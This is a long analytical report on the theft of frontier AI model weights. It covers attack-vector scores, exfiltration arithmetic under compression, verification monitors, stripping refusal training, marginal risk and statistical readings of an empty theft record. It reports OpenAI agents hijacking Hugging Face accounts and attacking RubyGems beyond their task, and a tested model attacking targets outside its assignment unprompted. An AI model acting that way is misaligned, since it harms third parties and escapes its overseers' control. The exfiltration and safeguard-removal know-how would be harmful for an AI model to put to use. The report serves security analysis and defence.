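| Bribing or recruiting an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate inside the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Amateurs get the lowest score on 28 of the 38 vectors. Criminal groups and insiders get a 4 or 5 on 13 of them, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states get a 5 on 20.

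Each of those twenty 5s means that a top state has at least an 80% chance of succeeding with one kind of attack, but under RAND's definitions its chance of stealing the weights could be lower. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, except that when an attack was aimed at a specific defence, they assumed the company had that defence. A developer with stronger protection should be harder to attack. The experts also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remained. If a theft took four steps and each had an 80% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed 41% of the time.

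That product could be too low, because success at one step often makes the next easier. States can also afford many attempts, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Its experts also thought the scores might underestimate the threat because states may have methods that nobody else knows about and can reuse tools they have already paid for, which makes another attack cheap. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A company would have a particularly hard time protecting its weights if its own government decided to take them.

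The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the scores are least certain for the attackers most likely to succeed. They differed widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and human spies, and less on ordinary hacking. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and Ding's conviction two years later fits that judgement.

Distillation offers a rough check on the experts' scores, and they may have rated its chance of success too low. They gave OC4 operations a 20 to 40% chance, and two years later American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling leading models. But RAND had marked this score as one that could change very quickly.

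The scores also predate agents that can do much of a hacker's work. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, months and dollars. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face within days. If agents can replace much of the labour, a small group might now manage what took ten professionals in 2024, though it would still lack a state's spies and legal cover. No published scores account for this.

RAND has extended the framework since 2024 but has not set out to redo the scores for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The report lists 44 attack vectors, defines five matching levels of protection, and suggests that most frontier developers may already follow practices close to the lower levels. Another RAND report draws on the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries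 to examine how governments could make companies follow security standards, which is a separate question from how hard the weights are to steal.

### Size as a defence

Weight files are enormous, unlike a document containing secrets, and RAND's researchers expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. How much the size helps depends on how fast an intruder can transfer the data out.

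A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the system that stores the weights, the same transfer takes 100 days.

The extra time matters because the developer may discover the thief before the copy is complete. Suppose it has the same chance p of noticing on each day of the transfer. Then the thief finishes undetected with probability

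P(success) = (1 − p)ᵀ

where T is the number of days. With p at 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a transfer of 100 days succeeds 13% of the time. One that takes a single day succeeds 98% of the time.

A cap on outgoing data is harder to apply than the arithmetic suggests, because a model that serves customers has to send out answers. Ten gigabytes holds two to three million plain-text answers of 1,000 tokens each. That might be enough for a small service but would be far too little for one like ChatGPT, and images and audio use up the cap much faster. The cap also has to cover all routes out of the store combined, and it would not stop an employee who can plug in a portable drive.

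Recent work on compression weakens this defence, because a smaller file takes less time to send. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that weights can be made 16 to 100 times smaller with little lasting loss, if the thief is willing to spend computing power on restoring the model afterwards. For a one-terabyte file, reductions of that size would change the transfer times as follows:

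| Limit on outgoing data | Full file | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 6 days | 1 day |

OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done at Hugging Face. In a week, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day could take 70 gigabytes. That is 7% of the full file, which is probably useless, but it could be the whole of a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its size.

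Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, so their figures leave out the steps that RAND's experts were scoring. Their best-documented result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test. The restored copy of a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.5 on the same test, while Alibaba, its developer, reports about 70 for the original, though the researchers had also retrained this copy on far less text. Their evidence that larger models shrink even further rests on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which does not show that the restored model works well. The ratios also assume weights stored in 16 bits. If a developer already stores them in eight bits, the 16-fold saving falls to eightfold, and a one-terabyte file would take about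 12 days to copy out under the 10-gigabyte cap instead of 6.

Checking a model's outputs strengthens the defence because answers with data hidden in them differ from what the model would have written. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a second, separately protected server to repeat the calculation and test whether the model could plausibly have produced each answer. They calculate that this would slow a thief trying to stay undetected by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

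The researchers tested the method only on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and it protects only against theft through the answers a model sends to customers. They also give two different false-alarm rates, one in a hundred in the abstract and one in ten thousand in the introduction, which is a large difference for a company that handles millions of requests a day.

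If both headline figures held on the same system, the check's effect would be about 12 times that of a 16-fold compression, but only twice that of a 100-fold compression. So a model's size can still delay a theft, provided the developer limits and inspects the data leaving the store. Size offers hardly any protection if the connection is fast and unmonitored.

### From "breached" to "weights could be taken"

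After each of these incidents, people have argued that a company that can't protect its messages can't protect its models either. The argument has some merit, because the same management sets the budget for protecting both, and an intruder who reads internal messages may learn who has access to the weights and how the systems are arranged. The Russian group that broke into Microsoft's email went on to reach source code.

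A breach of office systems is weak evidence about the security of a separately protected weight store, because such breaches are common even at developers that guard their most valuable files well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over several years intruders get into the offices of 90% of the developers that protect their weights badly and 70% of those that protect them well. Because these rates are close, someone who thought a developer equally likely to be either kind should raise the chance that its weights are badly protected only from 50% to 56% after hearing of an office breach there. A test aimed at the weights themselves would be much more informative. If testers could copy the weights at 60% of the badly protected developers and 10% of the others, a successful test would raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

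Companies can restrict access to weights more easily than to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of them away. Hundreds of employees also need this material every day. Weights are a specific set of files, and most people who work with a model never need to copy them, so locking them up doesn't stop everyone's work. An intruder who gets into a forum, a Slack workspace or an engineer's documents can therefore find many insights without getting close to the weights.

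How far apart the two are depends on whether the developer has actually separated them, which outsiders usually can't see. At Fireworks, intruders reached customers' unfinished weights. Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code and the agents' movement through OpenAI's research systems are stronger warnings than anything that happened in a chat forum, because both were closer to where people build and run models. The security assessments that the Financial Times described are more directly relevant to the question, but that report remains unverified.

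## What could a thief do with stolen weights, and how much harm would that add?

A well-equipped thief could probably run a stolen frontier model and make it stop refusing requests, and the developer would have no way to cut off access. The added harm is harder to estimate because governments and criminals already get similar help from open-weight models and from hosted models accessed through fake accounts. On most measures, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so a thief's advantage might not last long. The added harm would probably be greatest if a rival state stole a model that its developer had not yet released.

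### Running the copy

A model can't run until its weights are loaded into the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do its arithmetic. Many accelerators have 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen. Manufacturers usually sell the chips in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for one copy of the model and 280 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Newer chips have more memory, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200s could just about hold the model.

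Some models need more hardware. Forkast (2026) puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 35 of the 80-gigabyte chips, or five servers. Developers generally don't publish the sizes of leading closed models.

At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the 16 chips in two servers cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. A successful criminal gang could afford that. If one copy of the model running on two servers generates 5,000 tokens a second and a hacking agent uses 50, that copy could run 100 agents. A thief would need 24 servers to run as many agents as OpenAI had working in the Hugging Face incident. A public service with 50 million users, each wanting 10,000 tokens a day, would need a data centre with about 18,500 chips.

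A thief is therefore unlikely to make money by opening a rival to ChatGPT. *Why Steal Model Weights?* (Banerjee), a short post that its author calls hastily written, argues that even a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, adds that developers increasingly get better answers by letting a model do more computation on each one, which the thief would also have to pay for. If the thief used the model as heavily as a leading company does, running it could cost far more than the theft had saved in training.

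Running costs are a much smaller obstacle for a thief with a few valuable tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, gives an example in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A long simulated hacking attempt using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the advertised rate. A thief's costs would differ, but even ten times that amount would hardly deter an intelligence agency.

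The thief also needs code that fits the model. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guesses that rebuilding the code from the weights alone could take one person anywhere from many months to millions of years, depending on how unusual the design is. Having only the weights is a rather artificial case, though. Another participant points out that an intruder who can reach the weights can very likely reach some of the code too, which makes the rest much easier to work out.

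### Losing the safeguards

The only safeguard that comes with stolen weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and experiments on open-weight models show that removing it is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported removing the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200. The model then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two sets of test questions and kept its general abilities.

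This is still largely true of later models. UK AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for someone who has the weights. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found signs that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models. But CAISI warns that people who run an open model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards however well it resists such prompts.

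These findings are about open models, and nobody has publicly tested them on a stolen closed one. A trillion-parameter model would cost more to retrain than Llama 2 did. Still, developers also train closed models to refuse, and a thief who can afford the servers to run such a model can probably afford to alter it.

Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data can prevent this kind of retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its gpt-oss open models stayed below its threshold for high capability even after OpenAI trained them for harmful tasks. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but OpenAI's strongest closed models are more capable.

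Some leading models evidently keep abilities that their developers don't want everyone to use. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it can no longer be sure its newest models are too weak to help a skilled person with dangerous biological research. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict many biological questions. The filters block access to the model's knowledge without removing it, so a thief with the weights would have knowledge that Anthropic's customers can't get.

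### A rival state

A state might want a stolen model for spying, weapons development or its own AI industry. Governments can start on all of these without stealing weights. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic caught a group that it links to Russian intelligence using Claude against more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, its AI agents rewrote them until the software no longer detected them. A user in China whom Anthropic connects to military research institutions built software for choosing which air defences to attack first, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

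These users reached the models through Anthropic's servers, so the company could see what they were doing, ban their accounts and in many cases warn others. Its filters also blocked many, though not all, of the requests from a group in Yemen that was writing guidance software for missiles. A state with its own copy would avoid the bans and the filters. It would also no longer reveal its plans to a foreign company, which may matter more to an intelligence agency than a few refused requests.

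Anthropic has also assessed its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports safety tests, it said that the model in this state could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work. *Uplift* is how much more people can do with the model than without it. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

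This is the most direct public statement about what a stolen frontier model might add, because it concerns a leading closed model with its safeguards removed. But it is the developer's judgement of its own product, and outsiders can't easily check it. It also concerns well-resourced actors, the kind RAND's experts thought most capable of obtaining the weights.

There is more outside evidence about hacking. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that UK AISI had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off, which is roughly the condition of a stolen copy before the thief alters it. Without being asked, Astra completed a simulated attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages depend on how often the models chose to attack as well as whether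 they could, so they may understate what Astra would achieve if told to attack. They also suggest that a thief might have trouble controlling the model.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in another UK AISI test, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore show that the models can plan and carry out a long attack, but not how often they would succeed against a well-protected ministry.

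### A criminal group

Criminals mostly want money, and stolen access to hosted models already serves them well. Anthropic found suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, using Claude to break into companies. In one case they went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. They used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They paid nothing for servers, whereas a gang with stolen weights would have to find and pay for its own.

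A gang could try to sell the weights instead. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay more than $100 million for them, but doubts they would be worth much if a free model were only a couple of months behind.

Free models can already do some serious hacking. *Open-weight models*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a newer open model in the same series as GLM-5.2. The Firefox developers had published the code for some security fixes before users received them. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

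The strongest closed models are far ahead of open ones on harder tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score as 76.2%, and ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives Kimi K3's as 32.2%. The American models ran code of their choice in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. This difference would matter little to a gang that relies on stolen passwords, but one that breaks into well-protected companies might find a stolen model very useful if it had people who could act on the results.

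### A small group seeking mass harm

A small group that wanted to cause mass deaths would have the most alarming use for a model, but would be the least likely to succeed in stealing one. RAND's experts gave amateurs their lowest score on most methods of attack. Such a group would be more likely to get the weights after someone else had stolen and published them. Banerjee imagines activists publishing stolen weights because they believe every model should be free, but thinks a government would avoid doing so because being found out would damage its diplomatic relations.

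The best experiment on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

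Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could hide a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial does show that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, which is a reason for anyone who expected that to lower their estimate of the danger from models of that period.

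But the participants used models from mid-2025, and the leading models have improved a good deal since then. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested beginners, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors, who already have trained staff and equipment.

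Results from tests of knowledge are more worrying. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. But answering questions is easier than making an experiment work, which is where most of Hong's participants failed. UK AISI also finds that models are getting better at helping people with laboratory work as they do it, so Hong's trial may soon be a poor guide to how much models help.

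### The marginal-risk argument

*Marginal risk* is the risk a stolen model adds beyond what the thief could already do with other tools. Bengio and colleagues use the term for open-weight releases, but the same reasoning applies to theft. If a criminal could do the same damage with a free model, stealing a closed one adds no harm, however bad the damage is.

One argument that theft adds little harm is that open models keep catching up with closed ones. Suppose a thief steals a model on the day its developer releases it, and an open model reaches the same level four months later. Anyone can then download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, so the theft has brought the danger forward by four months at most, and by less if the thief needs time to get the model running. On this view, a government worried about misuse should worry more about the open models that everyone will soon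 have.

The thief's head start in months, W, is

W = L + e − d

where L is the time open models take to catch up after a closed model's release, e is how long before the release the theft happens, and d is how long the thief needs to get the copy working. The table takes d to be two months, which is a guess.

| Measurement of the lag | Lag (L) | Head start if stolen on release day | Head start if stolen three months before release |
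|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months | 5 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months | 7 to 8 months |
| General ability, if public tests show only half the gap | 8 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag of the best open models since January 2026. The average gap in ability was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so "four months" may understate the gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

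UK AISI compared the open model GLM-5.2 with older Claude models on two kinds of hacking test. On 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. UK AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. Open models seemed to be catching up, since UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

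That trend may not have lasted. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had ever measured. The institute said its result did not predict whether open models would match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later in July, found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models. By October, Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking.

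The tests themselves may also be unreliable. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The paper acknowledges that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and the gap look too big. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that CAISI and Epoch both test models with much simpler software than programmers normally use, so neither measures what a model can do with its usual tools.

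A lag in months can also obscure how far ahead the leader is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Someone who stole Fable 5 that day would have had a model that scored well above any free one, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long that advantage would last.

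### Why a few months could be enough

A thief can do a lot of harm in a few months, even though the marginal-risk argument is right that the thief's advantage shrinks. The criminals Anthropic caught needed only hours to rob a company. Attackers can get the abilities of the best closed models without safeguards only after a lag, which UK AISI treats as time for defenders to prepare using those models. A theft shortens that lag, and if it stays secret, defenders won't know they have less time to prepare.

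The four-to-seven-month lag also starts from the release date. Developers may use a model internally for months before they release it, and they hold some models back. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public, for example. A thief who took such a model could have an ability that no free model or ordinary subscription provides. Outsiders can't easily know how much further ahead the unreleased models are, because published comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can use.

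An unreleased model might be most valuable to a rival state as help with its own AI research. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes research five times as fast. If a stolen model made a state's researchers m times as fast for W months, the state would gain (m − 1) × W months of progress. With a head start of five months, a model that made them five times as fast would gain the state 20 months, and one that made them 20% faster would gain it one month. The larger figure is only a thought experiment, and the state would also need enough chips to run the model and test its ideas. But this benefit could outlast the stolen model, because the state would keep the better models it had built even if an open release followed months later.

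Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk a great deal even if each one looks acceptable compared with the one before. If each of ten steps raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%. A theft that looks minor compared with the latest open model may therefore be serious compared with what was available two years earlier. But it would be wrong to blame the thief for an increase that the open releases had already caused.

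The comparison also assumes that companies will continue to publish strong open models. If they stopped, or if governments restricted such releases, a stolen model would keep its advantage for longer.

### Cheaper ways to get the same help

Even a thief who could get the weights might have better options, because weights lose commercial value quickly. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of four each year, as methods and chips improve. If a model cost $400 million to train, matching it would cost about $250 million after four months and $100 million after a year. This limits how much a competitor would pay for an old copy. But an old model can still be harmful, since it can do whatever it could do on the day of the theft.

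Knowing how to train models may be worth more than having one. Banerjee notes that the weights reveal the model's design but little about how the developer made it. A state that learned the methods could keep producing better models if it had enough chips, while a state that stole only the weights would need to steal again to get a better one. Weights are ready to use, though, which would matter to a state that is in a hurry or can't afford a large training run. A capable intruder might well take both.

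Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities without a break-in. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects. The original's safeguards don't transfer. But distillation may not fully substitute for stealing the weights. The Decoder reports a suggestion that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest hacking tasks. Distilling a model that the public can't use is also difficult, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5.

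Hosted access is the easiest option, and bans do not reliably end it. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries secret access to Claude, and the operator returned within days. Such access can be useful even for sensitive biology. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, and the filters allowed it.

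The filters did stop some of the most dangerous work. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Because the filters blocked such requests on the stronger models, the researcher had to use two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they gave only limited help, mostly with clerical work. The researcher worked at a credible institution, and Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm. For someone who did, a stolen copy of a stronger model could offer help that a fake account would not.

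## What does an empty record say about probability?

As of early December 2026, the public record held no confirmed theft of a closed-weight frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that such thefts are uncommon. If five developers had held frontier weights for three years and every theft became public, the empty record would be compatible with up to about one theft a year across all five. If only a quarter of thefts became public, the limit would be about four a year. The true number may well be zero.

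### The rule of three

Suppose that thefts happen at random, at an average rate of λ per developer-year. A developer-year is one company holding frontier weights for one year. The Poisson formula, which statisticians use for counts of rare events, gives the chance of seeing no thefts in n developer-years:

P(no thefts) = e^(−λn)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The higher the rate, the more surprising an empty record would be. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for λ:

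e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

This result is called the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, an empty record would occur less than one time in twenty.

Five developers over three years make 15 developer-years, so the upper limit is 3/15, or 0.20 thefts per developer-year. Both inputs are illustrative, since someone else might count more companies or start from an earlier year. The limit should not be read as an estimate, because much lower rates also fit the record. A rate of 0.01 would leave the record empty 86% of the time and a rate of 0.05 would do so 47% of the time, so 15 developer-years without a confirmed theft are only weak evidence for one rate over the other. The difference matters in practice, because among five developers the lower rate means a theft every twenty years on average and the higher rate means one every four.

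Before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, space shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI, points out that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough expert judgements.

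So far the calculation assumes that everyone would hear about a theft. Let d be the disclosure probability, the chance that someone would both detect a theft and make it public. Publicly known thefts then happen at a rate of λd, and the limit becomes

λ ≈ 3/(n × d)

| Disclosure probability (illustrative) | Upper limit per developer-year | Upper limit for five developers over three years |
|---|---|---|
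| 1.0 | 0.20 | 3 thefts |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 6 thefts |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 12 thefts |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 30 thefts |

The empty record alone doesn't rule out thirty secret thefts. They are hard to believe for other reasons, such as the number of people who would have to keep quiet.

Strictly, d should be the chance that a theft would have become public by now. The public learned of the early-2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum more than a year after it happened. If disclosure usually takes a year, the latest year without a publicly known theft provides almost no evidence, which leaves only 10 developer-years. With d at 0.25, the limit then rises from 0.80 to 1.2.

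### Updating a belief on silence

An analyst who already has an opinion about the risk can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far the silence should change it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that such a theft would become public 30% of the time. Out of 100 imaginary worlds like ours, 20 contain a theft, and in 14 of those nobody hears of it. The other 80 are also silent. So a theft has occurred in 14 of the 94 silent worlds, which is about 15%. As a formula,

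P(theft | silence) = P(theft)(1 − d) / [P(theft)(1 − d) + P(no theft)]

If she thought that thefts become public 90% of the time, only 2 of the 82 silent worlds would contain one, and her estimate would fall to about 2.4%. Two people who start from the same 20% and look at the same record can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of six, solely because they disagree about how often thefts become public. A pessimist who starts at 60% and sets d at 30% still ends at 51%.

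### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula that seems to avoid choosing a starting opinion. After s events in n trials, his rule of succession puts the chance of an event in the next trial at

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no thefts in 15 developer-years, the chance for the next developer-year is 1/17, or 5.9%. But the formula does contain a starting opinion. Laplace treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence came in, which amounts to adding one imaginary theft and one imaginary clean year to the record. Other opinions amount to other imaginary records, and the answer changes with them:

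| Starting opinion (illustrative) | Imaginary record | Chance of a theft in the next developer-year, after 15 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's: every probability equally likely | 1 theft in 2 developer-years | 5.9% |
| About 5%, loosely held | 1 theft in 20 developer-years | 2.9% |
| About 20%, firmly held | 10 thefts in 50 developer-years | 15% |

All these figures assume full disclosure. Someone with a firm prior belief barely changes their estimate, because that belief is weighted like 50 imaginary developer-years and the real record has only 15. Laplace applied his rule of succession to whether the sun would rise tomorrow, but noted that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. Knowledge of how thefts happen can likewise outweigh a short record.

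The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If each year for the whole industry is one trial, there have been three clean trials, and the chance of a theft somewhere next year is 1/5, or 20%. This is higher than 5.9% mostly because it covers all five developers at once. After n clean trials, Laplace's assumptions give the chance of at least one event in the next m trials as m/(n + m + 1). With 15 clean developer-years, the chance of a theft in the next five is 5/21, or 24%.

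The choice of unit makes a bigger difference when exposure is growing. Suppose attackers made 1,000 serious attempts to steal weights in the past three years and will make another 1,000 next year. The chance of a theft next year is then 50% if we count by attempts and 20% if we count by calendar years. Nobody outside the developers and the intelligence agencies knows how many attempts there have been.

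### How long intruders stay hidden

Nobody has measured d for weight theft, but there is some evidence on how well companies detect intruders in general. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay longer, often by hiding in network equipment that security software doesn't monitor. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, whom companies hire without knowing who they are. Some intruders who used a hidden-access program called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

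Old intrusions are also hard to reconstruct. Kutscher says that companies' standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. If a company with that policy finds an intruder on day 122 of an intrusion, it no longer has logs from the first 32 days. If the intruder copied the weights during that time, even a completely honest company might be able to confirm the break-in but not the theft.

These figures probably make detection look better than it is, because Mandiant can only time intrusions that somebody eventually found. But most of Mandiant's clients are not frontier developers, which may keep logs longer and watch their weight stores more closely. Detection also seems to be improving. Companies noticed the first signs themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.

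OpenAI has also needed outsiders to discover some of what its agents had done. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May 2026 and used them to test the site's defences. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found this activity months later. OpenAI had already disclosed part of the May incident, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. The agents also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Two people familiar with that incident said OpenAI's staff learned that its AI was responsible only after a safety group found out.

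Those agents left traces on other organisations' systems, where outsiders could find them. Someone who copied weights might leave traces only on the developer's own machines, in which case the public would depend mainly on the developer to notice the theft and on someone to disclose it.

### Who would make a theft public?

Some thieves would reveal the theft themselves. An activist who wants everyone to have the model has to publish it, so d is close to 1 for such thefts. A gang that demands money has to tell the victim, though the victim may pay and keep quiet.

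A state spying on a rival has strong reasons to keep a theft secret. If the developer doesn't know about the theft, it won't close the route, and the spies can return for the next model. The state also avoids sanctions and a diplomatic row, and the victim's government doesn't start preparing for an opponent with the same model. The most capable states are also the attackers that RAND's experts thought most likely to succeed. With d at 0.1 for them, the limit is two thefts per developer-year, which is too high to be useful.

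State secrets do get out, though. Defectors talk, other intelligence services intercept communications, and American prosecutors and agencies have publicly accused Chinese companies and individuals. If a state gave the stolen model to its own companies, more people would also be able to reveal the theft. So d is probably well above zero even for states, and it rises over time.

Victims have mixed motives for disclosing a theft. A developer that admits to one may lose customers and investors and face questions about its earlier promises. OpenAI's executives kept the forum intrusion from the public and the FBI, but Fireworks told its customers about incomplete models within about a month of finding the first breach. A breach that affects many customers is hard to keep secret, but a developer that loses its own weights may have no customers to notify.

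### What the law requires

New laws on frontier AI could increase disclosure, but the American ones don't require developers to report every theft of weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an autonomous cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone normally fits neither clause. A collapse in the developer's share price would not count either, because lost equity value is not damage to property under the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

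The injury condition is a particular problem for weight theft because the thief runs the copy where the developer can't see it. If the developer never learns that the model helped injure someone, the duty to report never arises.

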